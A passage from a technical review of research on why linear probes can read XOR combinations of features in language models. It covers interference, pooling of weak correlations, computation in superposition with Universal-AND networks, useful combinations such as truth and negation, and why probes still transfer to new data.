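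Cunningham also expected some interference in small models, but the evidence for this is weak. The Pythia-70m probes exceeded 75% only at one layer of one checkpoint. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) looked for the simplest probe that could solve each of five Boolean tasks at six layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. At every layer tested, linear probes read the basic features perfectly and were enough for AND and majority votes, but XOR required a probe that multiplies pairs of inputs. This result is evidence against interference only if the probes received the full activations, because a probe that receives only the scores of the basic features has to multiply them to compute their XOR, whatever the model does.

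To test the idea, Cunningham suggested training a small model on an artificial task that has a known set of features and doesn't reward learning their XORs. If interference is responsible, the XORs should become more readable as the model has to learn more features. Cunningham also suggested disabling the heads and neurons that matter most for one feature and checking whether the XOR is still readable, but had less confidence in this test because it might delete an XOR that the model had learned to compute, or leave part of an accidental one in place.

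### Pooling many weak correlations

Marks favored a different explanation, though he wasn't satisfied with it. In this explanation, the model has good reason to represent an AND. For example, if a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan", both together usually mean the basketball player, so the model could plausibly give the combination its own direction. A probe can then read the XOR from a + b − α·AND for any α above 1.

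"Alice" and "not" don't combine into anything as recognisable as Michael Jordan. But a trained model has many features, and some may be slightly more active when both words are present than the sum of the words' separate effects. Features for people contradicting each other, or for a speaker denying something in a script, might behave this way. None of them is the AND, but a probe can add up their small contributions and subtract the total, as it did for Michael Jordan.

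Summing many features can make an XOR readable even if each feature carries only a weak signal. Suppose that, after subtracting the effects of s and c, each feature contains the product sc with a coefficient of 0.1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. One such feature gives only 54% accuracy on the XOR. Summing n features increases the signal in proportion to n but the noise only in proportion to √n, so about 540 features would give 99% accuracy. If the features share some of their noise, adding more of them may help much less.

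The shuffled model doesn't count against this account, because the pooled features come from useful computation that shuffling destroys. Marks still found the near-perfect accuracy surprising, because it would require either many features with the right correlations or a few with strong correlations and very little noise. He had picked the two properties arbitrarily, so he saw no reason for many features to correlate strongly with their AND but only weakly with each property.

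Pooling and interference make different predictions about which pairs of features should have readable XORs. Pooling depends on what the features mean, so it should work better for combinations that matter somewhere in ordinary text. Interference needs only shared heads or neurons, so it could affect unrelated features too. Pooling has difficulty explaining the pair has_true and has_banana, which describe the two words added after a passage of generated text, because it is hard to think of many features that would track "true banana".

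### Prominent pairs, larger combinations and the remaining gap

If interactions arise by accident, the strongest features should have the most readable XORs, because the interaction term in a neuron grows with the strength of both inputs. One reader made a similar prediction without the formula, saying that single words and other very salient features would combine with many things, and weaker features with few. The prediction fits the contrast between the city statements and the Amazon reviews, where the XOR of name and sentiment reached at most 75%. It fits has_alice XOR label only if truth is also a prominent feature. The reader thought it was, because a plainly false statement stands out, but Marks doubted that truth would be among a model's 50 most salient features over text in general.

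Accidental XORs should also fade quickly as they involve more features, which Shah calls the decay postulate. A ReLU neuron without a bias contains no three-way XORs at all. Flipping the signs of all inputs leaves |z| unchanged but reverses the sign of any product of three features, so |z| cannot contain such a product, and z contains only single features. A bias or a further layer can bring three-way XORs back, but only weakly. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* covers random ReLU neurons with random biases. With d inputs, the squared coefficient of an XOR is roughly proportional to 1/d² for two features and 1/d⁴ for three. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, these are one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million.

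The decay depends on the kind of neuron and the size of the weights. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) analysed very wide random networks and found that simple functions dominate in ReLU networks. With S-shaped units, large weights and many layers, this bias toward simple functions can become arbitrarily weak. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* describes a similar limit in neuroscience. Random connections make simulated neurons respond to combinations of stimuli, but covering combinations of many stimuli this way takes far more neurons than necessary, unless learning adjusts the connections.

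Some XORs seem too prominent to be accidents. The correctness of a Yes or No answer is an XOR, and a model may represent it as clearly as any basic feature. Marks thought it would be hard to explain such cases as accidents. Shah agreed, and attributed those XORs to their usefulness to the model and the rest to accident.

The near-perfect accuracy on the remaining XORs is still hard to explain as an accident. If activations on each side of the XOR are normally distributed along the probe's direction, 99% accuracy requires the two means to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart. A small interaction term can separate them that far only where activations vary little for other reasons. The uniform city statements may provide such directions, and a probe with 5,120 weights can combine many of them. But has_true XOR has_banana reached similar accuracy after passages of generated text, which should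 vary far more. Explaining that result as an accident would require showing that LLaMA-2-13B encodes the two words redundantly enough, or computes them with enough shared components. Roger's tests with artificial vectors and Marks's tests with shuffled weights don't measure this.

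## Does computing many ANDs in few neurons make XORs readable?

Sharing neurons can cause errors, as in the explanations so far, but it can also be efficient. To recall facts, a language model has to recognise combinations such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and it may need to recognise far more of them than it has neurons. A layer can do this if each neuron contributes to many ANDs. Such a layer can also make the ANDs of unrelated features readable, and therefore their XORs, because XOR is a + b − 2·AND. If language models compute this way, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" could be readable even though nothing in the model needs it.

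### A sparse network for every AND

Hänni and colleagues study this possibility using a task they call Universal-AND. The input is a list of m features, each 0 or 1, and at most s are 1 at once. One layer of d ReLU neurons processes the list, and a linear readout must recover the AND of any two features to within an error of ε on every allowed input. The obvious solution gives each pair of features a and b its own neuron, which computes ReLU(a + b − 1), so 100 features would need 4,950 neurons.

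Their construction needs far fewer neurons when m is very large. Each neuron connects to each feature with a small probability p and a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1. It therefore outputs 0 if at most one of its features is active, 1 if two are, and 2 if three are. To read the AND of a and b, one averages the outputs of the neurons that connect to both.

These neurons also respond to other features, which causes errors. Suppose p is 5% and there are 10,000 neurons, so that a and b share about 25 of them, and suppose three features are active in total. The readout then has these average values:

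| Active features | Average readout | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
| a and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
| three others | less than 0.01 | 0 |

Each additional active feature adds about 0.05 to the first two values. If a and 20 other features were active, the readout would average 1 even with b inactive. The method therefore depends on sparse inputs.

A particular pair can do worse than average, for example if a and b happen to share few neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p to (log m)²/√d, so each pair shares about (log m)⁴ neurons. This is enough to keep all pairs close to the average. The number of neurons then needs to grow only as (log m)⁸/ε², whereas using one neuron per pair takes about m²/2 neurons.

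This result describes how the number of neurons grows, and it doesn't guarantee savings at realistic sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and constant factors ignored, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of feature pairs.

If the features themselves arrive in superposition, the layer has to read them from overlapping directions, which adds more error. The theorem for this case needs about √m/ε² neurons, up to powers of log m, while the paper's abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3). (Merely storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, as Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*.)

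One reader of an early version worried about treating interference as random noise. The connections are chosen at random once and then fixed, so the same combination of features causes the same error every time, and these errors could build up over several layers. For deeper networks, the construction adds layers that reduce errors in the features between rounds of ANDs.

The sparse construction makes XORs readable only when its neurons are combined with the residual stream. The neurons all output 0 when a is the only active feature, as they do when no feature is active, so no readout from these neurons alone can give the XOR. But the residual stream also carries a and b, and a probe on the stream can compute a + b − 2·AND. If a, b and AND each have an error of at most ε, the XOR has an error of at most 4ε.

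### Random weights also work

When Hänni and colleagues first presented this work online in January 2024, they described an experiment in the discussion that included XORs. They trained one-layer networks with 100 neurons on Universal-AND and on the same task with XOR. They then replaced the first layer with new random weights, froze it, and trained only the readout. The errors were about as small as in the fully trained networks. Nearly all the errors they plotted were below ¼, which is the best an additive encoding can do for AND. They considered this weak evidence because they had not settled how small the errors must be to count as success.

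Kaarel Hänni then found an argument for why random weights are enough. Suppose each neuron draws its weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and has no bias. To read a function of two features, give each neuron the readout weight

α·[both weights positive] + β·[first weight positive] + γ·[second weight positive] + δ,

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The average output must be correct in the four cases, which gives four equations for the four coefficients. With many neurons, the actual output stays close to the average. The right-hand sides of the equations can be the truth table of AND, of XOR or of any other function, so the same neurons serve all of them.

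The method requires the four equations to be independent, and ReLU's nonlinearity makes them independent. The averages below are in units of the weights' standard deviation and assume that no other feature is active. If only one of the two features is active, the average output is 0.40, both for neurons whose two weights have the same sign and for neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If both features are active, same-sign weights reinforce each other and the average is 0.80, while opposite-sign weights partly cancel and the average is 0.33. Subtracting the opposite-sign average from the same-sign average gives 0 unless both features are active, so the difference is AND up to a scale factor.

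The published proof uses this difference to show that the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d, so quadrupling the number of neurons halves it. In the online discussion, the team guessed that the average error is below 10/√d, which is 0.1 for 10,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's findings. If so, probes would be detecting combinations that the layer makes available whether or not later layers use them.

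Roger's random layers made XORs readable only when the inputs were highly redundant. This seems to contradict the result above, but his inputs were not sparse. Every entry was +1 or −1, so all the features contributed to every neuron's input at once, and any single pair had a comparatively small effect.

The result is also compatible with the counting argument, by which d numbers cannot explain all the variance of more than d independent features and their XORs, because a readout can be close to the right value on every input and still explain no variance. With 100 features and three active at random, a given pair is active together in one input out of 1,650. A readout that is off by 0.1 on every input then has a mean squared error more than 16 times that of always answering 0, but it still perfectly separates the inputs with both features from the rest. In Marks's data, each combination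 of features made up about a quarter of the texts, so a probe that found such a readout would score close to 100%. Shi and colleagues note that the theorem does not guarantee that a probe will find one from a few thousand examples.

Marks's shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B is harder to reconcile with the theorem. If random weights make every AND readable, the XOR of has_alice and has_not should have stayed readable after the shuffling, but it did not. However, the theorem concerns one random layer that receives clean features, few of which are active. Marks shuffled the whole model, including the layers that would have produced such features. A closer test would randomise the weights of a single layer in a trained model, leave the earlier layers intact, and probe the randomised layer's output.

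### A trained network with four classes of neuron

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not which weights training finds. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network on Universal-AND. His standard setup had 100 inputs, with exactly three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons followed by a linear readout for every pair of inputs. Nearly all pairs have no active input at any given time, so he weighted the loss to count cases with zero, one or two active inputs in a pair equally. He also penalised large weights.

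Training produced a dense solution. Each neuron had a substantial weight for all 100 inputs, and these weights clustered around two values, typically 0.1 and −0.25, with about three quarters near 0.1. There was no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. Every neuron contributed to every AND, even when there were enough neurons to assign a separate one to each pair of inputs.

Pick any two inputs, v1 and v2. The neurons then fall into four classes:

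- Class A has a weight of 0.1 for both inputs (about 56% of neurons).
- Class B1 has 0.1 for v1 and −0.25 for v2 (19%).
- Class B2 has −0.25 for v1 and 0.1 for v2 (19%).
- Class C has −0.25 for both (6%).

With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, a B1 neuron outputs ReLU(0.1 + 0.05) = 0.15 when only v1 is active, and 0 when both are, because its total is then −0.1. The full table, with the average outputs of the four classes, is:

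| v1 | v2 | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are AND and XOR. The network learned only ANDs, but XOR can be read from the same neurons with different readout weights. Because the four class columns are linearly independent, each of the 16 Boolean functions is a linear combination of them. Unlike in the sparse construction, these readouts don't need the residual stream.

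In the four-term formula, the XOR comes from the interaction term. Class A neurons contribute nothing to this term because they stay on in all four cases and are therefore linear. The whole term comes from classes B1, B2 and C, which a negative weight can switch off. With the classes in the proportions above, the interaction term is about 35% as long as the vector for v1 or v2, so the XOR is less salient than either input but far from negligible.

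The table leaves out the other active inputs. A third input adds 0.1 or −0.25 to each neuron, as much as v1 or v2 does. The readout reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of neurons. The noise also changes the average outputs and makes the four classes more alike, but a suitable readout exists as long as the averages remain linearly independent.

Newgas thinks training favours the dense solution because it averages over more neurons. The sparse construction reads each AND from a few neurons with little noise, while the dense network reads it from all d neurons, each of which is noisier. He roughly estimates that the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d for the dense network and to s/(√d·(log m)²) for the sparse one, so the dense network is better as long as s grows more slowly than √d/(log m)². The penalty on large weights also favours spreading a computation over many neurons.

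The two weight values are not essential. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the loss was only a constant factor worse, in line with Hänni's argument.

In a companion post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas proposes two reasons why XORs would be readable in language models. First, a model that needs any Boolean function of two features can get the others with almost no extra computation, as in the table. The second reason could apply even to pairs the model may never need to combine, such as "Alice" and "not". Suppose a model has two groups of features and needs ANDs within each group. Spreading both sets of ANDs over all the neurons may still be the best way to average out errors, and a readout could then combine a feature from one group with a feature from the other. Newgas has not tested this second idea.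 His network had to compute the ANDs of all pairs, so it had no pairs whose AND was unnecessary.

### The size of the readout weights

Marks had worried that readable XORs should make probes unreliable. If v2 is 0 in all the training data, v1 and the XOR of v1 and v2 have the same value on every example, so a probe could learn either. Newgas's table suggests why probes would favour v1. The readout for v1 is

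4A + (8/3)B1 − 4·B2 − (8/3)C.

(The formula printed for v1 in *Compressed Computation* has the coefficients of B1 and B2 swapped, so it gives v2.) The largest coefficient for v1 is 4, compared with 40/3 for the XOR. Class C, which has the 40/3 coefficient, has the fewest neurons, so each needs an especially large weight. Across individual neurons, the weight vector for the XOR is about 3.5 times as long as the one for v1, while the AND vector is only about 1.3 times as long. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so Newgas predicts that such probes will tend to learn v1 and still work when v2 is 1. He notes that a penalty on the sum of absolute weights can sometimes reverse this preference.

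The probe could also learn many other readouts that fit data in which v2 is always 0. Among those that output 0 without v1 and 1 with it, the one with the smallest weights differs from the two above. With the classes in the same proportions and no noise, it outputs 0.48 when only v2 is active and 1.35 when both inputs are. A cutoff of ½ therefore classifies all four cases correctly, which supports Newgas's prediction for the toy network, but the output for v2 alone is only 0.02 below the cutoff.

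### From toy networks to language models

Newgas's inputs arrive on separate channels, but a layer in a language model has to read its features from superposition. His solution also stops working when too many inputs are active. With 100 inputs, other solutions began to appear when around 10 were active, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks output about 0.4·(v1 + v2) for each pair, which gives 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for zero, one and two active inputs. This is AND in the weak sense, and an encoding that supports only such readouts has no readable XORs.

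Later experiments show that networks can share neurons without making XORs easy to read. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) examined a toy network thought to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, and traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well.

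That network's code is sparse, like the one in the original construction. Each input has a large positive weight (0.34 on average) to only five to seven of the 50 neurons, and a weight of about −0.02 to the others. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found similar sparse codes in a small ReLU network on a different task.

Two positive inputs hardly interact in such a code. If both equal 1, a neuron in the first input's code alone outputs 0.32, compared with 0.34 when only the first input is active. A neuron in both codes adds the two inputs. These average weights give an interaction term only about 4% as long as the vector for one input, lying almost entirely in the plane of the two inputs' vectors. A probe on these neurons could therefore hardly read whether exactly one of the two inputs is active. XORs become readable in Newgas's network because its many negative weights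 let one input switch off a neuron that responds to another.

The evidence from real language models is indirect. According to Hänni and colleagues, a network that computes in superposition over many layers has to remove interference while keeping the signal from its features. It should then be more sensitive to changes along feature directions than along mixtures of them. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed activations in an early layer towards a candidate feature direction, such as gender or wealth, or towards a mixture of two, and measured how far they had to push before a late layer changed by a set amount.

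After adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, an even mixture of candidate features typically needed a push about 5% larger than a single feature did. If only the overall size of the push mattered, there would be no difference, and for random directions there was almost none. This fits the prediction, but the researchers also consider other explanations, such as general robustness to unusual activations. The experiment did not test whether the models compute ANDs with shared neurons or whether their XORs are readable.

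No one appears to have found a circuit like Newgas's in a language model. He wrote in his post that there was indirect evidence but no solid example. The trained examples in the September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues are all small networks with artificial tasks. The theory also assumes that features are either on or off. Sentiment in a product review comes in degrees, which may be one reason its XOR with a name was much harder to read than the XORs in Marks's short statements.

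Unlike pooling, shared neurons could also explain why has_true XOR has_banana is readable. In a layer like Newgas's, the two words don't have to be related in meaning, as long as the layer receives a clear signal for each and few other features are active at the same time.

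## Do models compute some combinations because they are useful?

Training rewarded Newgas's toy network for computing ANDs, and readable XORs arose as a byproduct. A utility explanation would be that training rewards a model for computing some XORs directly, or for having many combinations ready for later layers to use. Shah expected such explanations to account for some XORs but not all.

### Combining features with "not"

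Negation is the natural example of a useful XOR. A statement about whether Turin is in Italy is true if Turin is in Italy or the statement contains "not", but not both. A model that tracks truth therefore needs an XOR with has_not. Shah suggested that the model might compute XORs with has_not all the time and use only some of them. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" would then be a by-product of a procedure that is useful elsewhere. Such a procedure would combine one feature at a time with "not", so it wouldn't produce three-way XORs by default.

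Usefulness could also explain why XORs have low salience. Basic features help with more predictions than their XORs do, so training should devote more of the model's resources to them. For instance, training usually penalises large weights, so it might give larger weights to basic features than to their XORs.

Marks found the idea about "not" sensible, but it doesn't apply to has_true XOR has_banana. He thought any explanation of such pairs based on usefulness would have to be more subtle, namely that training taught the model to compute lots of XORs, including many it never needs. This weakens Shah's argument that models don't develop multi-way XORs because these are much less useful than two-way ones, since Marks's two-way XORs already seemed useless. A procedure that computes such two-way XORs but never XORs of XORs might need some record of which features are basic.

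### Combinations computed in advance

One reader compared the XORs to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network computes many nonlinear functions of its input and training adjusts only the readout. A transformer's early layers run before its later layers determine what the text requires, so the early layers might usefully compute many combinations for later layers to select from.

This led the reader to predict that XORs without a clear use would disappear when a model reaches very low loss, when training favours sparse networks, or when a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. The reader also predicted that deleting these XORs would make the model worse at learning new tasks, including from examples in its prompt. Marks questioned the reader's further claim that early layers have only local information, since attention gives every layer access to all earlier tokens.

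Marks had sketched a similar possibility, limited to word-level features. He noted that this would explain has_alice XOR has_not but not necessarily has_alice XOR label, because a statement's truth is not a word-level feature.

Training can in fact produce features before the model needs them. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, study features that an optimal predictor of the next token could do without. They describe two ways in which such features arise:

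- In pre-caching, later tokens attend to the current one, so errors in predicting later text can train the model to store a feature now.
- In circuit sharing, a feature is useful at some other position. Because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, the feature also appears where it is useless.

Researchers tested this with small transformers on sequences whose first half was random. The second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. In the random half, knowing that the previous token is "A" doesn't help predict the next token, but it does help predict the second half. Probes could read this feature in the random half, but they did much worse when the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing during training.

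Another experiment used a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, and probes read these squares less well than the others, as expected if usefulness matters. The immediate prediction made no clear contribution to the features for these squares. Circuit sharing contributed the most (a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.9 on the paper's scale of influence), followed by pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1).

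A combination that looks useless at the full stop where Marks took activations could therefore be useful at a later token. For example, knowing that Alice has just denied something may help the model predict Bob's reply. But both mechanisms require the feature to be useful somewhere, and it is hard to think of any text in which has_true XOR has_banana would be useful.

### Do models mark features as basic?

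Marks also considered whether a model might record which features are basic. The model would write the XOR of two basic features weakly, but would write a combination strongly if it was important enough to count as basic. If researchers could find this record, they might be able to use it to list all of the model's basic features. Marks thought the idea was too tidy to describe a real language model.

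Another reader asked why the model would need a record, since it could write derived features with smaller magnitudes. Shah similarly suggested that differences in usefulness and accidental mixing would both produce the differences in salience during training.

Marks replied that something in the model has to differ between prominent XORs, such as the correctness of a Yes or No answer, and all the others. He would count even a difference in the size of weights as tracking. Shah accepted that weights might differ in this way, and added that derived features might instead have more interference because they share their directions with a larger number of other features. By the end they disagreed mainly about whether any of this was surprising. Both thought the difference might help to identify basic features, but neither measured it.

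### Common and useful combinations

Theory gives some reason to expect training to favour useful combinations. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, showed in a simplified model that the next-token objective and gradient descent together promote linear representations of concepts. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a 2026 ICML paper, extends this analysis to interactions between features. It assumes a fixed list of possible interactions and a representation with too few dimensions to keep them all. Under these assumptions, training preserves the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction, and makes them linearly readable.

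In the simplest case, where the interactions are orthogonal, an interaction's priority is how often it occurs times how useful it is when it does. A simplified example shows why the two should be multiplied. Suppose a combination occurs at one token in 1,000, and knowing it lowers the prediction loss there by 2 units. This lowers the average loss by 0.002 units per token. Another combination occurs at one token in ten, but knowing it lowers the loss there by only 0.001 units. This lowers the average loss by 0.0001 units per token, which is 20 times less. A model with room for only one of them should therefore keep the rarer one.

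Real combinations overlap, so one can't always rank them separately. For example, texts that combine "Michael" with "Jordan" often also combine "Jordan" with "Bulls". In the general case, the theory first whitens all possible interactions, rescaling them to be uncorrelated and equally variable, and then selects a subspace of them. The result doesn't depend on which combinations researchers choose to name.

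The paper tests the theory in synthetic settings, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models. In all three, the directions the theory identified became the most linearly readable. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective and selective directions for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The steering result doesn't extend to the pretrained models, so the evidence there concerns whether the directions can be read, not whether the models use them.

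By this law, the combination of "true" and "banana" should be among the last that a model keeps, because it is very rare and has no evident value for prediction. Its near-perfect readability in LLaMA-2-13B therefore needs another explanation, unless the model has room for a great many interactions. Overlap between interactions could help explain the combination of "Alice" and "not". If the model keeps a direction for any named speaker who denies something, this pair would have a component along that direction and might be readable for that reason. This resembles Marks's idea that probes pool many weakly correlated features.

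### Names and compound words

Names are the clearest example of why a model needs combinations. A language model's last layer uses a linear map to compute a score for each possible next word, and the odds between two words depend exponentially on the difference in their scores. If the model encoded a full name as the sum of one vector for each part, then (ignoring normalisation) "Michael" and "Jordan" would each multiply the odds of "basketball" by a fixed factor, whatever the other name was.

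Suppose the odds of "basketball" against some ordinary word are normally 1 to 10,000 and should be even after "Michael Jordan". If "Michael" and "Jordan" each multiply the odds by a separate factor, the two factors must multiply to 10,000, so each might be 100. But then the odds would also rise to 1 to 100 after "Michael Smith" and after "the River Jordan", without justification. Lowering one factor would require raising the other. With a separate direction for the AND of the two names, the model can raise the odds only after the full name.

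Models also need to combine features to handle compound words. After "hot dog", "mustard" is more likely and "barked" less likely than you would predict from "hot" and "dog" separately. The model has to use attention to move information about the first word to the second, and then respond to the two together.

The XOR of "Michael" and "Jordan" has no such use, because it groups Michael Smith with the River Jordan. The XOR still becomes readable once the model gives the AND its own direction. So usefulness can explain a readable XOR even when only the AND is useful.

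### Truth as a match between subject and attribute

Truth is a useful combination that has the form of an XOR. Among the four statements that name Paris or Rome as the capital of France or Italy, a statement is false when it is about France or names Paris, but not both. If a model encoded the city and the country only by adding a vector for each, a linear probe could not separate the true statements from the false ones.

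Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, study how training produces a truth direction. They propose that tracking truth helps a model predict text because true statements tend to occur near each other, as do false ones. In a set of 2,913 annotated news articles, about 2% of event mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what follows.

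Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In each sequence, the attributes were either both correct or both random. Knowing which kind a sequence is lowers the loss on the last attribute by at most one bit, when half the sequences are correct, and by only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In a simplified one-layer version, the subject and the attribute each add a vector. The two vectors largely cancel if the subject and attribute match, and otherwise both leave a remainder. The representation is still additive, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false at this point. The normalisation step then creates the interaction term that makes them separable, by rescaling every vector to the same length. Suppose the squared length is 2 for true pairs and 4 for false ones, and that both have a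 component of 1 in some fixed direction. After rescaling to length 1, this component is 0.71 for true pairs and 0.5 for false ones, so a probe can separate them with a threshold.

Training went through two phases. With 99% true sequences and 512 subjects, a one-layer model memorised nearly all the facts within 1,000 batches. At that stage, it gave the memorised answer with near certainty even after a false statement. A linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident in the memorised answer on false sequences. This timing is consistent with the model using the direction. Small transformers trained on simple English statements went through the same phases.

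When all the training sequences were true, a truth direction still appeared in the simplified version, whose attention was fixed, even though it was not useful. When training could also adjust the attention, the model learned to ignore the first subject and attribute, and no truth direction emerged. The same combination can therefore be a by-product in one network but depend on its usefulness in another that can learn to drop it.

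The pattern was more gradual in Pythia-6.9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each checkpoint short sequences of factual statements with a true or false context. In the table, a probe score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the probe separates the two contexts perfectly. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was about the final word after a false context.

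| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score for truth | Added uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The truth signal became readable while the model was still memorising facts. It also built up over many layers, with no sign that normalisation created it, so the mechanism in Pythia probably differs from the one in the toy model.

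### Where the explanations make different predictions

Utility and incidental explanations both allow XORs to be readable, but they differ on where, when and how strongly XORs should appear:

| | If the XOR is useful | If the XOR is incidental | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | readable by the layer that needs it | builds up as layers mix the features | no full comparison of layers for Marks's pairs |
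| Training stage | appears as the model starts to benefit from it | appears as the basic features become strong | truth fits the first; little data on arbitrary XORs |
| Salience | can be as high as for a basic feature | low | low for XORs of wording, higher for correct answers |
| Three-way XORs | readable where they are useful | much weaker than two-way XORs | no systematic comparison in language models |
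| Removal | predictions get worse | predictions stay the same or improve | untested for arbitrary XORs |

Different versions of this explanation make different predictions about layers. If models compute combinations in advance, arbitrary XORs should be readable in early layers. Another reader of Marks's results expected accuracy on XORs to be lower before layer 14, the layer Marks used, because he thought models take several layers to build general-purpose representations that make many tasks linearly solvable. Houghton and colleagues measured interactions that grow with depth, but this doesn't settle the matter, because those interactions are useful and could also grow through accidental mixing.

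*Linear Steerability in Language Models* found that single concepts became steerable only at intermediate stages of training, and that related concepts, such as anger and sadness, became steerable at different times. Steerability correlated strongly with how linearly separable a concept was. The same measurements on an arbitrary XOR would show whether it becomes readable without ever becoming steerable.

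Some three-way XORs are useful. Whether the answer "No" to "Is it true that Turin is not in Italy?" is correct depends on whether Turin is in Italy, the "not" in the question, and the answer itself, and reversing any one of these reverses the result. If usefulness matters, this XOR should be far easier to read than an XOR of three unrelated words. A model could also build it in two steps, by first computing whether the statement is true and then comparing that with the answer.

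### Removing or adding a combination

A combination is useful to a model only if later layers respond to it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* argues that whatever a transformer's components read through linear maps must be linearly encoded, but what is linearly encoded is not necessarily read by any component.

If the values of s and c are known for a text, subtracting sc·hSC from its activations removes the interaction term. Subtracting 2sc·hSC instead reverses the XOR's value. If the model uses the XOR, these changes should affect its predictions more than random changes of the same size.

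The test should use hSC itself, not the weights of a probe. Suppose the average activations on the two sides of an XOR differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, and texts scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second. The best linear probe gives the second dimension 100 times as much weight because it is less noisy. Adding the probe's weight vector to the activations would then change almost only the second dimension, although the XOR affects both equally. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance of the activations, which recovers the direction of the difference between the two averages. When the four cases are equally common, this is the direction of hSC. The paper also compares steering directions only at strengths that change predictions on neutral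 sentences by the same amount, so that a direction can't look effective just because it disrupts the model more.

Even for single concepts, probes often rely on directions that have little effect on the model's later computation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next word. Removing features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered that score but largely preserved the generated word. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases and hardly affected the probe's score. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes restricted to directions with a large effect on later computation were much better for steering than ordinary probes and nearly as good at detecting concepts.

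Ravfogel and colleagues causally tested a useful combination. Llama 3 8B gave a correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. The researchers then took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements and added three times this vector at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so later layers respond to this direction. Part of the direction should be an interaction term, because truth depends on how subject and attribute match. It may also contain basic features. The researchers made the false statements by replacing the language a person speaks with a different one, so some languages may have been more common in true statements than in false ones.

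Removing a useful XOR should raise the loss on ordinary text, while removing an accidental one should leave the loss unchanged or lower it. A change in the output alone would not show that an XOR is useful, because later layers may also respond to accidental interaction terms in ways that make predictions worse. If the model computes XORs in advance in case they become useful, removing them might barely change the loss on ordinary text but make the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. No one appears to have run such a test on has_alice XOR has_not, has_true XOR has_banana or any other arbitrary XOR in a language model.

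## Why do linear probes often still transfer to new data?

Researchers usually train a probe on a narrow dataset and then rely on it elsewhere. For example, they expect a truth probe trained on statements about cities to work on statements about chemistry. Many probes do transfer well, although Marks realised that readable XORs ought to prevent this, because a probe trained where some feature never varies would learn an XOR along with its target. The length of the interaction term relative to the feature's own direction explains much of this transfer.

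### A feature that never varies

Suppose researchers train a sentiment probe on film reviews and test it on product reviews. Let s be +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and let c be +1 for films and −1 for products. In the training data c is always +1, so s and the product sc, which encodes their XOR, have the same value on every example. The training labels therefore don't determine which of the two the probe learns.

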